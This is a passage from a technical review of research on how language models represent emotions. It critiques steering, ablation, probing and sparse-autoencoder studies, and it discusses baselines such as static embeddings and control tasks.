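V is a matrix whose columns are the other appraisal vectors, P projects any vector onto the space they span, and I leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose the unpleasantness vector is (1, 0) and the other-agency vector is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting other-agency onto unpleasantness gives (0.6, 0), and subtracting this leaves z = (0, 0.8). Adding z to an activation raises the other-agency reading without changing the unpleasantness reading.

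The researchers scaled z to length 1 and steered with it at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, with negative versions to weaken an appraisal. To change two appraisals together, they added or subtracted the two vectors before removing the overlap with the others. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the answers shifted as follows:

| Change | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | More joy and pride |
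| Less pleasantness | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | More anger |
| Less other-agency | More guilt |
| More pleasantness, more other-agency | More joy |
| More pleasantness, less other-agency | More pride, and no joy |
| Less pleasantness, more other-agency | More anger |
| Less pleasantness, less other-agency | More guilt and fear, and no anger |
| More pleasantness, less predictability | Surprise in place of pride |
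| Less pleasantness, less predictability | More fear than anger |

Pride appeared when Tak and colleagues reduced other-agency, which fits appraisal theory, since people are usually proud of what they have done themselves. The appendix is clear about this direction, but the main text could be read as saying that adding other-agency produces pride. The paper shows the shifts as stacked bars without percentages, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

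The layer also mattered. In early layers, adding pleasantness unexpectedly reduced joy and pride, and in late layers steering had much less effect.

### Appraisals or emotions

General disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce shifts this specific, with pride without joy in one case and guilt without anger in another. The layer-9 directions therefore carry information that distinguishes emotions roughly as appraisal theory describes.

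But the experiments did not directly test whether "I caused this" turns sadness into guilt. Tak and colleagues introduce their study with this example, yet they report steering results for pleasantness, other-agency and predictability, not self-agency. Reducing other-agency is different from increasing self-agency, because sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a dog dies of old age. The bars also show only how often the model gave each answer overall, so the extra "guilt" answers may have come from angry episodes instead of sad ones.

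A deeper problem is that the projection removes the overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions. The vector for other-agency may still point partly towards "anger" and away from "guilt", so adding it could change the answer directly, without the model inferring an emotion from an appraisal.

The pattern across layers is what we should expect if appraisal vectors work only through their overlap with emotion vectors. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, steering with the emotion vectors themselves failed in early layers and became much more effective after layer 9. Appraisal steering also worked in the middle layers, but it lost most of its effect in late layers, where the appraisal vectors no longer pointed in similar directions to the emotion vectors. Tak and colleagues instead attribute the late failure to appraisals and emotions having become separate concepts, which is also possible.

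One way to decide would be to remove the emotion vectors from z as well and steer at layer 9 again. If "guilt" still became more common, later layers would probably be deriving the emotion from the appraisal. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because removing the emotion vectors might also remove part of the appraisal.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals in the model may only be correlated with emotions, or that the influence may run from emotion to appraisal. A model might first recognise an episode as one of guilt and then infer that the writer was responsible. The steering results come from one model with 1 billion parameters. Results from the other nine models support the claim about middle layers, but not the claim about appraisals.

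### An intuitive theory of emotion

Even if better experiments confirmed that the model derives emotions from appraisals, it could be doing what people do when they predict how someone else will feel. People make these predictions using what psychologists call an intuitive theory of emotion. This theory may be wrong about how emotions arise, just as people's intuitions about how objects move can be wrong.

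Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a computer model of this intuitive theory. They used a game from a British television show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts a player's emotions in three steps:

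1. **Infer what the player wants and expects.** The model assumes that players choose actions likely to get them what they value, including money, fairness and a good reputation. It then reasons backwards from the choice with Bayes's rule: P(wants, beliefs | choice) ∝ P(choice | wants, beliefs) × P(wants, beliefs).
2. **Compute appraisals.** The model calculates how much the player values the outcome, how far it differs from what the player expected, and how it would have differed if either player had chosen otherwise.
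3. **Turn appraisals into emotions.** The model uses weights learned from people's predictions to convert 19 appraisal values into the strengths of 20 emotions.

For example, suppose that Arthur splits a pot of $100,000 because he thinks there is a 70% chance that Bella will split too. He expects 0.7 × $50,000 = $35,000. When Bella steals, he gets nothing, which is $35,000 less than expected. He would have won $50,000 if Bella had split, but still nothing if he had stolen. (The full model also puts money on a logarithmic scale and weights it by how much the player cares about it.)

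Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of 1,512 people, who saw each player's photo and a short description. Agreement was 0.854 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. It fell to 0.762 when the model could no longer infer wants and beliefs from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when it included only money. Social values matter because people's predictions depended on more than the payoff. A player whose opponent steals wins nothing either way, but people predicted more envy if that player had split and more guilt if the player had stolen.

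At no point did Houlihan and colleagues measure what a player felt. They say that they are modelling the intuitive theory and not testing its accuracy, and they note that people make systematic errors about others' emotions in some contexts. Their work makes it possible to separate two chains of causes:

- **How an emotion arises, according to appraisal theory:** situation → the person's appraisals → the person's emotion
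- **How an observer predicts it:** description → the appraisals the observer attributes to the person → the emotion the observer predicts

Changing the middle of the observer's chain changes the prediction, whatever happens in the person. Observers thought a software engineer would be more bothered than a city councillor by doing worse than an opponent. They also predicted more envy for the engineer in the same situation, and so did the model built by Houlihan and colleagues. This model would pass any steering test, whether or not appraisals cause emotions in people, because Houlihan and colleagues designed it to calculate emotions from appraisals.

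The steering experiments on Llama 3.2 1B intervene in an observer's process of judging emotion, because the model reads a description and names someone else's emotion. Although the labels and ratings came from people who had experienced the emotions themselves, these people started with an emotion word and recalled a matching event. Their idea of guilt, for example, therefore helped determine which events they reported as examples of guilt.

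Keeping only correctly labelled episodes makes the two chains even harder to tell apart. They diverge when a writer felt something a reader would not expect, such as sadness after an event that would make most people angry. The model is likely to mislabel such episodes, so they would be the first to be excluded. In the episodes that remain, the model's label always matches the emotion the writer reported.

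Even in people's own reports, appraisals only partly predict emotions. Houlihan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier used people's ratings of 25 appraisals to identify which of 14 emotions they had reported. It was right for 51% of 6,000 real events. Noisy ratings may explain many of the errors, but some may occur because emotions also have causes other than appraisals.

### Models' answers to appraisal questions

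If a model relies on general expectations about each emotion, its appraisals should be more uniform than people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested this by asking 72 people and eight language models the same questions. The researchers prepared 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each prompt was an instruction to imagine being in the situation and feeling a named emotion, then rate one of 17 appraisals, such as pleasantness or effort, from 1 to 11.

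The overall arrangement of the emotions was similar in people and models. But the models gave more similar ratings to different scenarios for the same emotion, and more distinct ratings to different emotions, than people did. The models also agreed more closely with one another about a typical case of each emotion than groups of people did. Giving the models demographic personas changed their ratings but didn't make this structure more human-like.

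Noise in the human data could explain part of the difference. Each human rating was an average over only about four people, and these averages were only modestly reliable (0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1). Random disagreement would spread out the ratings for each emotion and make different emotions harder to tell apart. The disagreement was not all random, since people's individual tendencies were fairly consistent between two halves of the scenarios (a correlation of 0.66). However, the comparison still mixes differences between people with variety within one person's concept of guilt.

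The study measured the models' answers, not their activations, and naming the emotion in the prompt may lead a model to recall what that emotion usually involves. Still, the results are easier to explain if models have learned typical appraisals for each emotion than if they assess each situation afresh. *Too Categorical to be Human* also cites a 2024 study by Ala Tak and Jonathan Gratch, in which a model reproduced the appraisals people attribute to others more accurately than the appraisals people report for themselves. A model that had learned an intuitive theory of emotion would probably show the same difference.

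## Whether language alone can supply emotion knowledge

A language model trained only on text has never had a racing heart or seen anyone cry, so if it has learned an intuitive theory of emotion, it probably learned it from text. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) used such a model to draw a conclusion about people. When they switched off the parts of the model that best matched human knowledge of emotions, it became worse at recognising emotions in Reddit comments. They concluded that knowledge acquired through language can be enough to infer what someone feels.

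The journal *iScience* published a revised version in November 2024. Tsinghua University's announcement, *Zhang Dan Research Group Publishes Study on Emotion Inference Mechanisms* (2024), lists the constructionist Kristen Lindquist as an author.

### Why a text-only model looked like a fair test

Readers recognise Horatio's grief when he says goodbye to the dying Hamlet, although he does not name it. Constructionists think readers do this using knowledge they gained partly through language, such as that loss leads to grief. In what Li and colleagues call the traditional view, emotion concepts consist of sensory and bodily experience, and words only activate or label them.

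It is hard to decide between these views by studying people, because anyone who knows the word "grief" also has years of bodily experience. Showing people emotion-related cues before a task can change how quickly they recognise an emotion, but this affects their access to the concept, not the concept itself. Brain damage can affect the concept, but the area most closely associated with word meanings is also connected to sensory areas. Magnetic stimulation of healthy brains is precise only to about a centimetre.

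A text-only model has language but no sensation, and researchers can switch off any of its units. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the original dispute with the narrower question of whether a system with no sensory experience could get emotion knowledge from language and use it to infer emotions.

### Prompts, units and human ratings

They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learned by filling in missing words. Its 12 layers contain 36,864 feed-forward units.

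Li and colleagues had the model judge whether a GoEmotions comment expressed a given emotion, for each of the dataset's 27 emotions. They placed 100 artificial tokens in front of the comment instead of written instructions, and adjusted the numbers in these tokens until the model gave the right answers, without changing the model itself. Each trained prompt contains 100 × 768 = 76,800 adjustable numbers. They trained 12 prompts per emotion from different random starting points.

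Average accuracy on new comments ranged from 68% for realisation to 96% for gratitude. Grief is so rare in GoEmotions that always answering "no" would be almost perfectly accurate on the full collection, yet the grief prompts averaged only 82%. The test sets therefore probably contained similar numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, which would put chance at about 50%. The model was more accurate for emotions on which human annotators agreed more (correlation 0.80).

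Li and colleagues also collected human ratings of each emotion on 14 attributes, taken from three kinds of theory:

| Kind of attribute | Attributes | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Valence, arousal | 30 people rated how each emotion makes them feel |
| Facial expression | Happy, angry, sad, afraid, surprised, disgusted | 30 people rated how well each emotion fits pictures of these faces |
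| Appraisal | Control, fairness, self-relatedness, other-relatedness, expectedness, lack of novelty | 299 people each recalled an event and rated it on 38 items, which the researchers reduced to six |

### Representational similarity analysis

A valence rating runs from 1 to 9, while a unit's value has no natural scale. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing differences between emotions. It starts with a dissimilarity matrix, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes as a symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal. For example, if people rate the valence of joy as 8, fear as 2 and anger as 3, the matrix is:

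| | Joy | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joy** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Fear** | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Anger** | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A unit in the model has its own matrix. Li and colleagues fed the model each trained prompt without any comment and recorded the unit's value. Suppose that unit A has values of 0.9 for the joy prompt, 0.1 for fear and 0.2 for anger, while unit B has values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Pair | Difference in valence | Difference in unit A | Difference in unit B |
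|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and fear | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Joy and anger | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fear and anger | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Kendall's tau measures whether two matrices put the differences in the same order. It takes every possible comparison between two differences and calculates

tau = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) / all comparisons

Unit A agrees with valence on all three comparisons, so its tau is 1. Unit B's values for joy and anger are further apart than its values for joy and fear, so it agrees on two comparisons and disagrees on one, which gives a tau of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A unit with its highest value for fear and its lowest for joy could also score 1, because only the sizes of the differences count. With 27 emotions, there are 351 pairwise differences and 61,425 comparisons between them.

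Researchers can also build a matrix from the values of many units. *Representational geometry* points out that this lets them compare a brain region with a computational model without working out which neuron corresponds to which unit.

For each attribute, Li and colleagues calculated tau for every unit and then ranked the units. Each attribute had significant matches in all 12 layers. The 14 sets of best-matching units must overlap somewhat, although Li and colleagues describe them as distinct populations. Each set has 4,000 units, for a total of 56,000, but the model has only 36,864, so the average unit belongs to about 1.5 sets.

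### Switching off the units

The researchers next had the model judge new comments while they set an attribute's best-matching units to zero. They removed between 1,500 and 6,000 units at a time, or 4% to 16% of the total. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random units:

contribution = accuracy without random units − accuracy without the attribute's units

For most of the 27 emotions, removing the attribute's units lowered accuracy more than removing random units did, and the gap was largest with 4,000 units removed. Li and colleagues plot the drops but don't list their sizes. Each emotion's result combines 168 pairs of runs (12 prompts for each of 14 attributes), so even a small drop could be statistically significant.

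Twelve of the 14 attributes made a difference when at least one of the tested numbers of units was removed. The exceptions were self-relatedness and the disgusted face. Appraisal theorists might expect self-relatedness to matter for emotions such as remorse and pride, but the test combined all 27 emotions and could have missed an effect limited to a few of them.

The comparison with random units shows that the damage did not come only from the number of units removed. But random units may matter less for tasks in general, because many of them may hardly change between prompts, whereas a unit can match an attribute only if its value changes.

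How Li and colleagues chose the units is also a problem, because units that differ between prompts may represent which emotion the model is supposed to look for. Removing them could then make the model do worse by disrupting its information about the task, even if its knowledge of emotions were intact.

The spread of the damage does not rule this out. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the 27 emotions fell into separate groups, some badly affected and others hardly at all. They suggest that one mechanism may support inferences about all the emotions. However, smudged questions would also affect every emotion. Their test is also very conservative. None of its 98 p-values was below 0.127, although about 12 would be if they were evenly spread between 0 and 1.

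A better control would remove units that change just as much between prompts but match none of the attributes. The researchers could also check whether the attributes' units matter for an unrelated task, such as recognising comments about sport.

### The match with people's similarity judgments

Li and colleagues also tested whether the attributes that matter most in the model matter most to people. In the revised version, 61 people (up from 15 in the first version) judged how similar the 27 emotions were. An attribute's weight for people was the rank correlation (tau) between its matrix and the matrix of these judgments.

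Every attribute had a significant weight except arousal and other-relatedness. The result for arousal is surprising, because the students in Barrett's study tended to emphasize arousal when they compared emotion words. One possible reason is that the GoEmotions list has no calm or sleepy emotions, so it varies less in arousal.

For each emotion, the researchers correlated the 14 attributes' contributions in the model with their weights in people's judgments. When they removed 4,000 units, the average correlation was 0.473 (p < 10⁻¹⁵). It was weaker for the other six numbers of units they removed.

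The tiny p-value comes from treating the 27 emotions as independent samples, but all 27 correlations use the same 14 human weights and the same 14 sets of units. If the sample is instead the 14 attributes, Fisher's formula gives z = 0.514 with a margin of 1.96/√11 = 0.591, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.08 to 0.80 and includes zero. This interval is only a rough guide. Averaging the contributions over all the emotions first would remove some noise and might raise the correlation, but some attributes, such as valence and the happy face, overlap heavily, so there are effectively fewer than 14. The evidence that the model and people rely on the same attributes is therefore suggestive at best.

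### Similar experiments on newer models

Later experiments on larger models have given mixed results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, looked for units in Llama 3.1 that respond mainly to one of Ekman's six basic emotions. In the 8-billion-parameter version, setting the disgust units to zero reduced accuracy for disgust from 96% to 37%. But removing the happiness units hardly changed accuracy for happiness, and removing the anger units slightly improved it for anger. In the 70-billion-parameter version, removing the disgust units made almost no difference.

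In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose units from the 8-billion-parameter model in a similar way but tested the model on different dialogues. Silencing an emotion's units raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust, and lowered it only for surprise. The researchers suspect that other parts of the model take over when units are silenced. Weakening the units instead, as they propose, lowered accuracy for all six emotions. However, their procedure strengthens the intervention whenever accuracy fails to fall during development, so almost any set of units might eventually seem important.

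These results make a single removal experiment harder to trust, but they do not directly contradict Li and colleagues, who removed a much larger share of the model's units. The later teams selected only about 1% of units, divided among the emotions, so more of the model was left to compensate. They also looked for units specific to one emotion, whereas an attribute such as valence applies to every emotion.

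The outcome researchers measure also matters. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), setting only two to four units per layer to zero sharply reduced how far activations extended along an emotion's direction, and zeroing up to 128 reduced it little further. But weaker activation along that direction does not necessarily make a model worse at recognising the emotion.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) reports more consistent results. Switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly impaired the models' recognition of that emotion. But these models process recorded speech, so the results are not evidence of what language alone can supply.

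None of these teams used human ratings of emotion attributes, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment by Li and colleagues on a newer model. RoBERTa's age matters little for the basic claim that text can supply emotion knowledge, because if a small model from 2019 could acquire that knowledge from text, the text must have contained it. But a newer model might rely on different attributes, or be less affected when researchers remove them.

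### From sufficient to necessary

The argument that language is sufficient depends less on the removal experiment than the paper's title suggests, because RoBERTa's accuracy already shows that a system can recognise emotions in text without sensory experience. The removal experiment is supposed to show that the model does this using something like human emotion knowledge instead of shortcuts, such as treating "thanks" as a sign of gratitude.

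Similarity analysis does not reliably distinguish knowledge from shortcuts. If pleasant emotions tend to have more telltale words than unpleasant ones, a unit that detects such words will partly match valence, and removing it will lower accuracy. Vision research has a similar problem. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes that neural networks often match visual cortex activity well but fail to account for most findings from psychological experiments on vision.

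Even if the model does use human-like knowledge, people may acquire theirs differently. Someone could learn the layout of Paris entirely from a guidebook, but most Parisians learned it by walking around. Learning it from the guidebook would show that words can convey the layout and that walking isn't necessary, but it wouldn't show how Parisians find their way home.

Li and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They call language-based knowledge "sufficient, at least in principle" for inferring emotions from text, and they concede in the first version of their paper that "it is challenging to verify any causal mechanism in the human brain conclusively". In their statement of the study's significance, they go further and suggest that people's inferences about emotions may depend on language. The experiment cannot support this, because RoBERTa, unlike people, had no source of knowledge other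 than language.

The experiment also doesn't test whether language shapes what people feel, which is the more controversial part of constructionist theory. For that claim, Lindquist and colleagues rely on experiments with people. In one, participants saw fear words, anger words or no emotion words before listening to unpleasant music. Those who had seen the fear words were later more likely to avoid risks, as frightened people tend to do. RoBERTa can't show this effect because it has no unpleasant sensation that a word could turn into fear.

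The result also fits poorly with Lindquist's version of constructionism, in which emotion concepts are partly bodily. In this view, knowing what sadness is includes re-enacting earlier feelings of heaviness and tiredness. Lindquist and colleagues contrast this with theories in which concepts are stored as abstract symbols. A text-only model has at most the abstract part of the concept. If that part is enough to recognise sadness in a Reddit comment, the comments may be a poor test of the richer concept that Lindquist attributes to people.

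### Labels, bodies and a task made of words

Li and colleagues trained the prompts on thousands of comments that people had labelled with emotions, so RoBERTa did not learn the task from ordinary text alone. They then used the model's responses to those prompts as its emotion knowledge. Some of the similarity between "anger" and "annoyance" could therefore come from the annotators, who often disagree about which of the two a comment expresses. Although the training did not change the model itself, each prompt has 76,800 adjustable numbers and could have learned something new rather than only bringing out what RoBERTa had already learned. Training the same prompts on a version of RoBERTa with random parameters would show how much they can learn without any knowledge from text.

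The trained prompts also leave out the emotion words. The prompt for remorse begins as random numbers, and the training examples are labeled only "yes" or "no", so nothing connects the prompt to the word "remorse" unless the word appears in a comment. Constructionists think the word is what holds an emotion category together, so asking a newer model in plain English whether a comment expresses remorse would be a more direct test. It would also require no training on labels.

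Another objection is that the people who wrote RoBERTa's training text had bodies. They described pounding hearts and clenched fists because they had felt them, so the model learned from bodily experience secondhand. This may be why five of the six facial expressions made a difference to a model that has never processed a picture. The objection counts against the strong claim that emotion concepts could have arisen from language without anyone feeling anything. It does not threaten the weaker claim that language can pass emotion knowledge on, since children also learn from speakers with bodies.

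The task consists entirely of words. Most traditional theorists would accept that someone who has read a lot can tell whether a written comment sounds grateful. Theorists disagree more about faces, voices and events, where language might add nothing to what people see and hear.

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, compared models on 2,180 of the film clips that Cowen and Keltner had studied. They gave descriptions of the clips to a language-only Llama model and showed the clips themselves to a version of Qwen that processes images. Each model made millions of judgments about which of three clips was the odd one out, and the researchers used these judgments to map the clips for each model.

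The language-only map recovered the emotion categories that people had reported slightly better. The correct category was among its top three predictions for 72% of clips, compared with 70% for the model that was given the clips themselves. But that model's map more closely matched brain activity in five people who had watched the same clips. Du and colleagues conclude that language may be enough for a coherent map of emotions, but that sensory experience is critical for one that resembles the brain's.

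The two models also differ in their makers and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sensory experience. A written description also leaves out much of what happens in a clip, so the language-only model may have done worse because it had less information about each clip, rather than because it learned about emotions only from text. Giving both models the same descriptions would help separate these explanations.

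In *More than labels*, people judged whether emotion words were pleasant or unpleasant, with no pictures or sounds to evoke a feeling. Activity in sensorimotor brain areas and in areas associated with emotion carried information about the words, even after the researchers accounted for valence and word length. People may therefore draw on bodily experience even in a purely verbal task, though the sensorimotor activity could also be a by-product of understanding the word.

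## How much of the match comes from word statistics or from the method

Sad stories tend to contain unpleasant words, so even a program that ignored word order could find a valence axis in a large collection of emotion stories. A model's match with human ratings is therefore evidence about what the model does with text only if it is closer than that program's match. The match also has to persist when researchers change the method, since probes can memorise their training data and different stories can produce different axes.

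### Valence before any layer runs

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or fast and slow. As Hollowell recounts, two of the main factors were evaluation (how good something is) and activity, which closely resemble valence and arousal. Osgood's factors describe word meanings in general, so they apply to "hospital" and "sunshine" as well as to "grief" and "joy". A model could therefore learn both axes from ordinary vocabulary without learning much about emotions.

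Hollowell cites Hollis and Westbury, who found in 2016 that valence was among the leading principal components of static word embeddings but arousal was not. Sofroniew and colleagues remarked that simple embeddings might show the same structure as Claude.

Hollowell measured how much of the match static embeddings can produce in Gemma 2. He followed the usual procedure for emotion vectors but averaged each story's static embeddings instead of its activations. This average ignores word order and context, so "She lost the race but found her dog" and "She lost her dog but found the race" have the same average, although most readers would expect the first woman to be happier.

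| Measure | Static embeddings | Two-thirds of the way through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence, six models | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Correlation with arousal, six models | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared", 27B base model | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the 27B base model, the static embeddings account for about 23% of the variance in valence ratings (0.479²), compared with 52% at layer 31 (0.720²). Words alone can therefore produce a little under half of the valence match. The static embeddings are closer to layer 31 in their full table of similarities between emotions, which scores 0.88 against the layer 31 table, where 1 means identical.

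Before Hollowell removed the main directions of neutral text from the static vectors, their valence correlation was below 0.08 in the 2B and 9B models. A researcher who cleaned only the emotion vectors this way would have concluded that the layers of these models create almost the whole valence axis.

The layers seem to add more to arousal than to valence, but Hollowell's claim that the network has to build arousal goes further than the evidence. With 45 rated words, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.45. He also looked for arousal only on the second component, although his own results show that it can move to the third. He cites a 2017 study by Hollis and colleagues that recovered affect norms from static embeddings, so these embeddings may contain arousal information that doesn't dominate any leading component. Fitting several static components to the arousal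 ratings, as he did with the components at layer 31, would give a fairer comparison.

Prompts whose words hardly change give better evidence that the layers add something. Sofroniew and colleagues had a user tell Claude about taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The readings on the emotion vectors changed with the dose. A static average could change only through the digits, so Claude must combine the number with the rest of the sentence. This shows that individual vectors respond to context, but word statistics could still explain much of how all 171 emotions are arranged.

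Predicting human ratings of single words is an even easier test. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) used 12 text encoders, models that turn a text into one vector, to predict ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. If "pleasure" is in the training set and "pleasurable" is in the test set, a method can succeed by copying the rating of "pleasure". To limit this, the researchers grouped related words and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

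With the best encoder, predicting each word's ratings from those of its nearest neighbours explained 59% of the variance, compared with 64% for a linear regression and 68% for a small neural network. A model can therefore match affect norms fairly closely if it places words with similar meanings near one another, whether or not it has an axis for valence. This also weakens the evidence from Wu and colleagues, who predicted ratings of held-out words from sparse autoencoder features, unless they kept words related to the held-out ones out of the training set.

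### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs its own baseline because it can learn a pattern that the model never represented. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks as a way to separate the information in activations from the capacity of the probe.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell from a word's activation whether the word is pleasant. For the control task, she flips a coin for each word in the vocabulary. "Picnic" might get label A, "funeral" A and "holiday" B, and each word keeps its label in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with meaning, so a probe can score above 50% only by memorising which word has which label. Here are invented results for two probes, tested on new sentences that contain the same words:

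| Probe | Pleasant or unpleasant | Coin-flip labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Neural network | 94% | 89% | 5 points |

The neural network probe is more accurate than the linear probe, but it could have got nearly all of that accuracy by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task, where each word is given a random label that the probe can only memorise. The linear probe has higher selectivity, so its accuracy is better evidence that the activations separate pleasant from unpleasant words.

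The same logic applies when researchers fit an axis to ratings. If the ratings are random, an ordinary regression with k components and n words will explain k/(n − 1) of their variance on average. With 10 components and 27 emotions, that is 10/26, or 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. Sun and colleagues' fitted correlation of 0.87 for arousal should be compared with a baseline of this kind rather than with zero, although the ridge regression they used would lower the baseline somewhat. Their test on new words avoids this problem, and arousal did much worse on it.

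Control tasks detect memorisation, but not every kind of shortcut. A probe for sadness that responds to the word "tears" would pass, because the word correlates with sadness but not with the random labels used in the control task. Control tasks also cannot show whether a probe for blame is actually detecting anger. Checking that requires testing the probe on examples that all express the same emotion.

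### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations and how easily someone can label its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores require a trained model. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. A language model then labelled the features and tested the labels.

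In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. A random network transforms its input in a meaningless but consistent way, so a word such as "afraid" produces a recognisable pattern each time it appears. Scores fell to around chance when the researchers gave every token a new random embedding at each occurrence, which removed that consistency.

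The trained networks had more sophisticated features, though. Their features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few.

Wu and colleagues built their emotion space from features that were active on single words, so they could probably have assembled 26 similar sets of features from an untrained model. Their predictions of human ratings would be harder to reproduce with such a model. In a fully random network, "joy" and "delight" would have no more in common than "joy" and "gravel", so the ratings of some words would be little help in predicting the ratings of others. Repeating the analysis on a randomised model would show how much of the result depends on training.

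In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features and the best type found 43%, yet all four explained 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features.

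The study compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions on Gemma 2 2B, whose true features are unknown. The editing score measures how precisely someone can change one fact in the model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The two columns show results for different types of autoencoder.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
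| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Completely random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that rivals full training is also the least random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but they could still have learned a great deal. For example, if r is the starting direction and u is a concept's direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

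Even so, the partly random versions produced features that were easy to label, including one for words that express kindness and positive traits. In a test that used the single best feature to detect concepts such as sentiment, completely random directions did as well as trained ones at one level of sparsity, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance. Such chance matches are the main worry about searching a dictionary for each of 27 emotions.

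Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a case against using them. They also list earlier studies with negative results, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which they cite as evidence of poor generalisation across tasks. After reviewing experiments on synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear when these methods recover the true features.

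These objections apply less strongly to Shu and colleagues' features, because removing them changed the emotion that the model named, and a random network gives no meaningful answers that could be changed. But the editing scores above suggest that interventions can succeed even with a partly random dictionary, so a successful removal doesn't prove that each feature is a natural unit of the model's emotion knowledge.

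### Stories written by a model

Claude wrote the stories used to derive the vectors for both Claude and Gemma 2. Hollowell read a sample of 300 and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. This clarity may be a problem, since Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such stories could favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. Claude has presumably learned how people think about emotions, and its stories carry that knowledge into any model that processes them. Some of the match between Gemma and people could therefore come from Claude's writing.

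This concern is realistic for arousal, which depended more on the writer than on the reader in the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues. Valence was much less sensitive to the writer, and the studies of Reddit comments also found it in text written by people.

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the overall emotion space does not depend on the stories, even though the valence axis they recover from it does. Their evidence for the first claim is indirect. For each set of stories, they measured how similar the layers were to one another, and the two patterns looked alike. But two quite different arrangements of emotions could both change little from layer to layer. Comparing the arrangements from the two sets of stories at the same layer would test the claim directly.

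### Peaks on digits and punctuation

More than half of Gemma's 171 emotion vectors responded most strongly to tokens that are not emotional words, which one might not expect if each vector represents an emotion. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 documents and found the token with the highest reading for each. For 90 vectors (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". He calls this count a minimum because he did not judge whether the top tokens for the other vectors were relevant words.

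Many of the numbers came from a dataset that replaces names with codes such as NAME_1. In a sentence about an overjoyed person, the highest reading could fall on the "1". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document. Across the top 20 documents for every emotion, 148 contained the word for that emotion, but the reading peaked on that word in only nine.

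These peaks are weaker evidence against the emotion directions than they seem. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66% of the time, so extreme readings tend to fall there whatever a direction represents. Models may also store a summary of the surrounding sentence at punctuation and names, as earlier work on sentiment found. The passages around the peaks often fit the emotion, though some of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" came from a patent for a combustion engine. The average reading over a passage is therefore more trustworthy than the location of its peak.

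Hollowell also found that, in ordinary text, emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens. The two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.907, but much of this agreement follows from the mathematics. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the readings on two vectors u and v would be exactly cos(u, v), whatever the vectors meant. To show that the result is about emotion, he would need to compare the emotion vectors with meaningless directions that have the same cosine similarities to one another.

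### Eight choices at once

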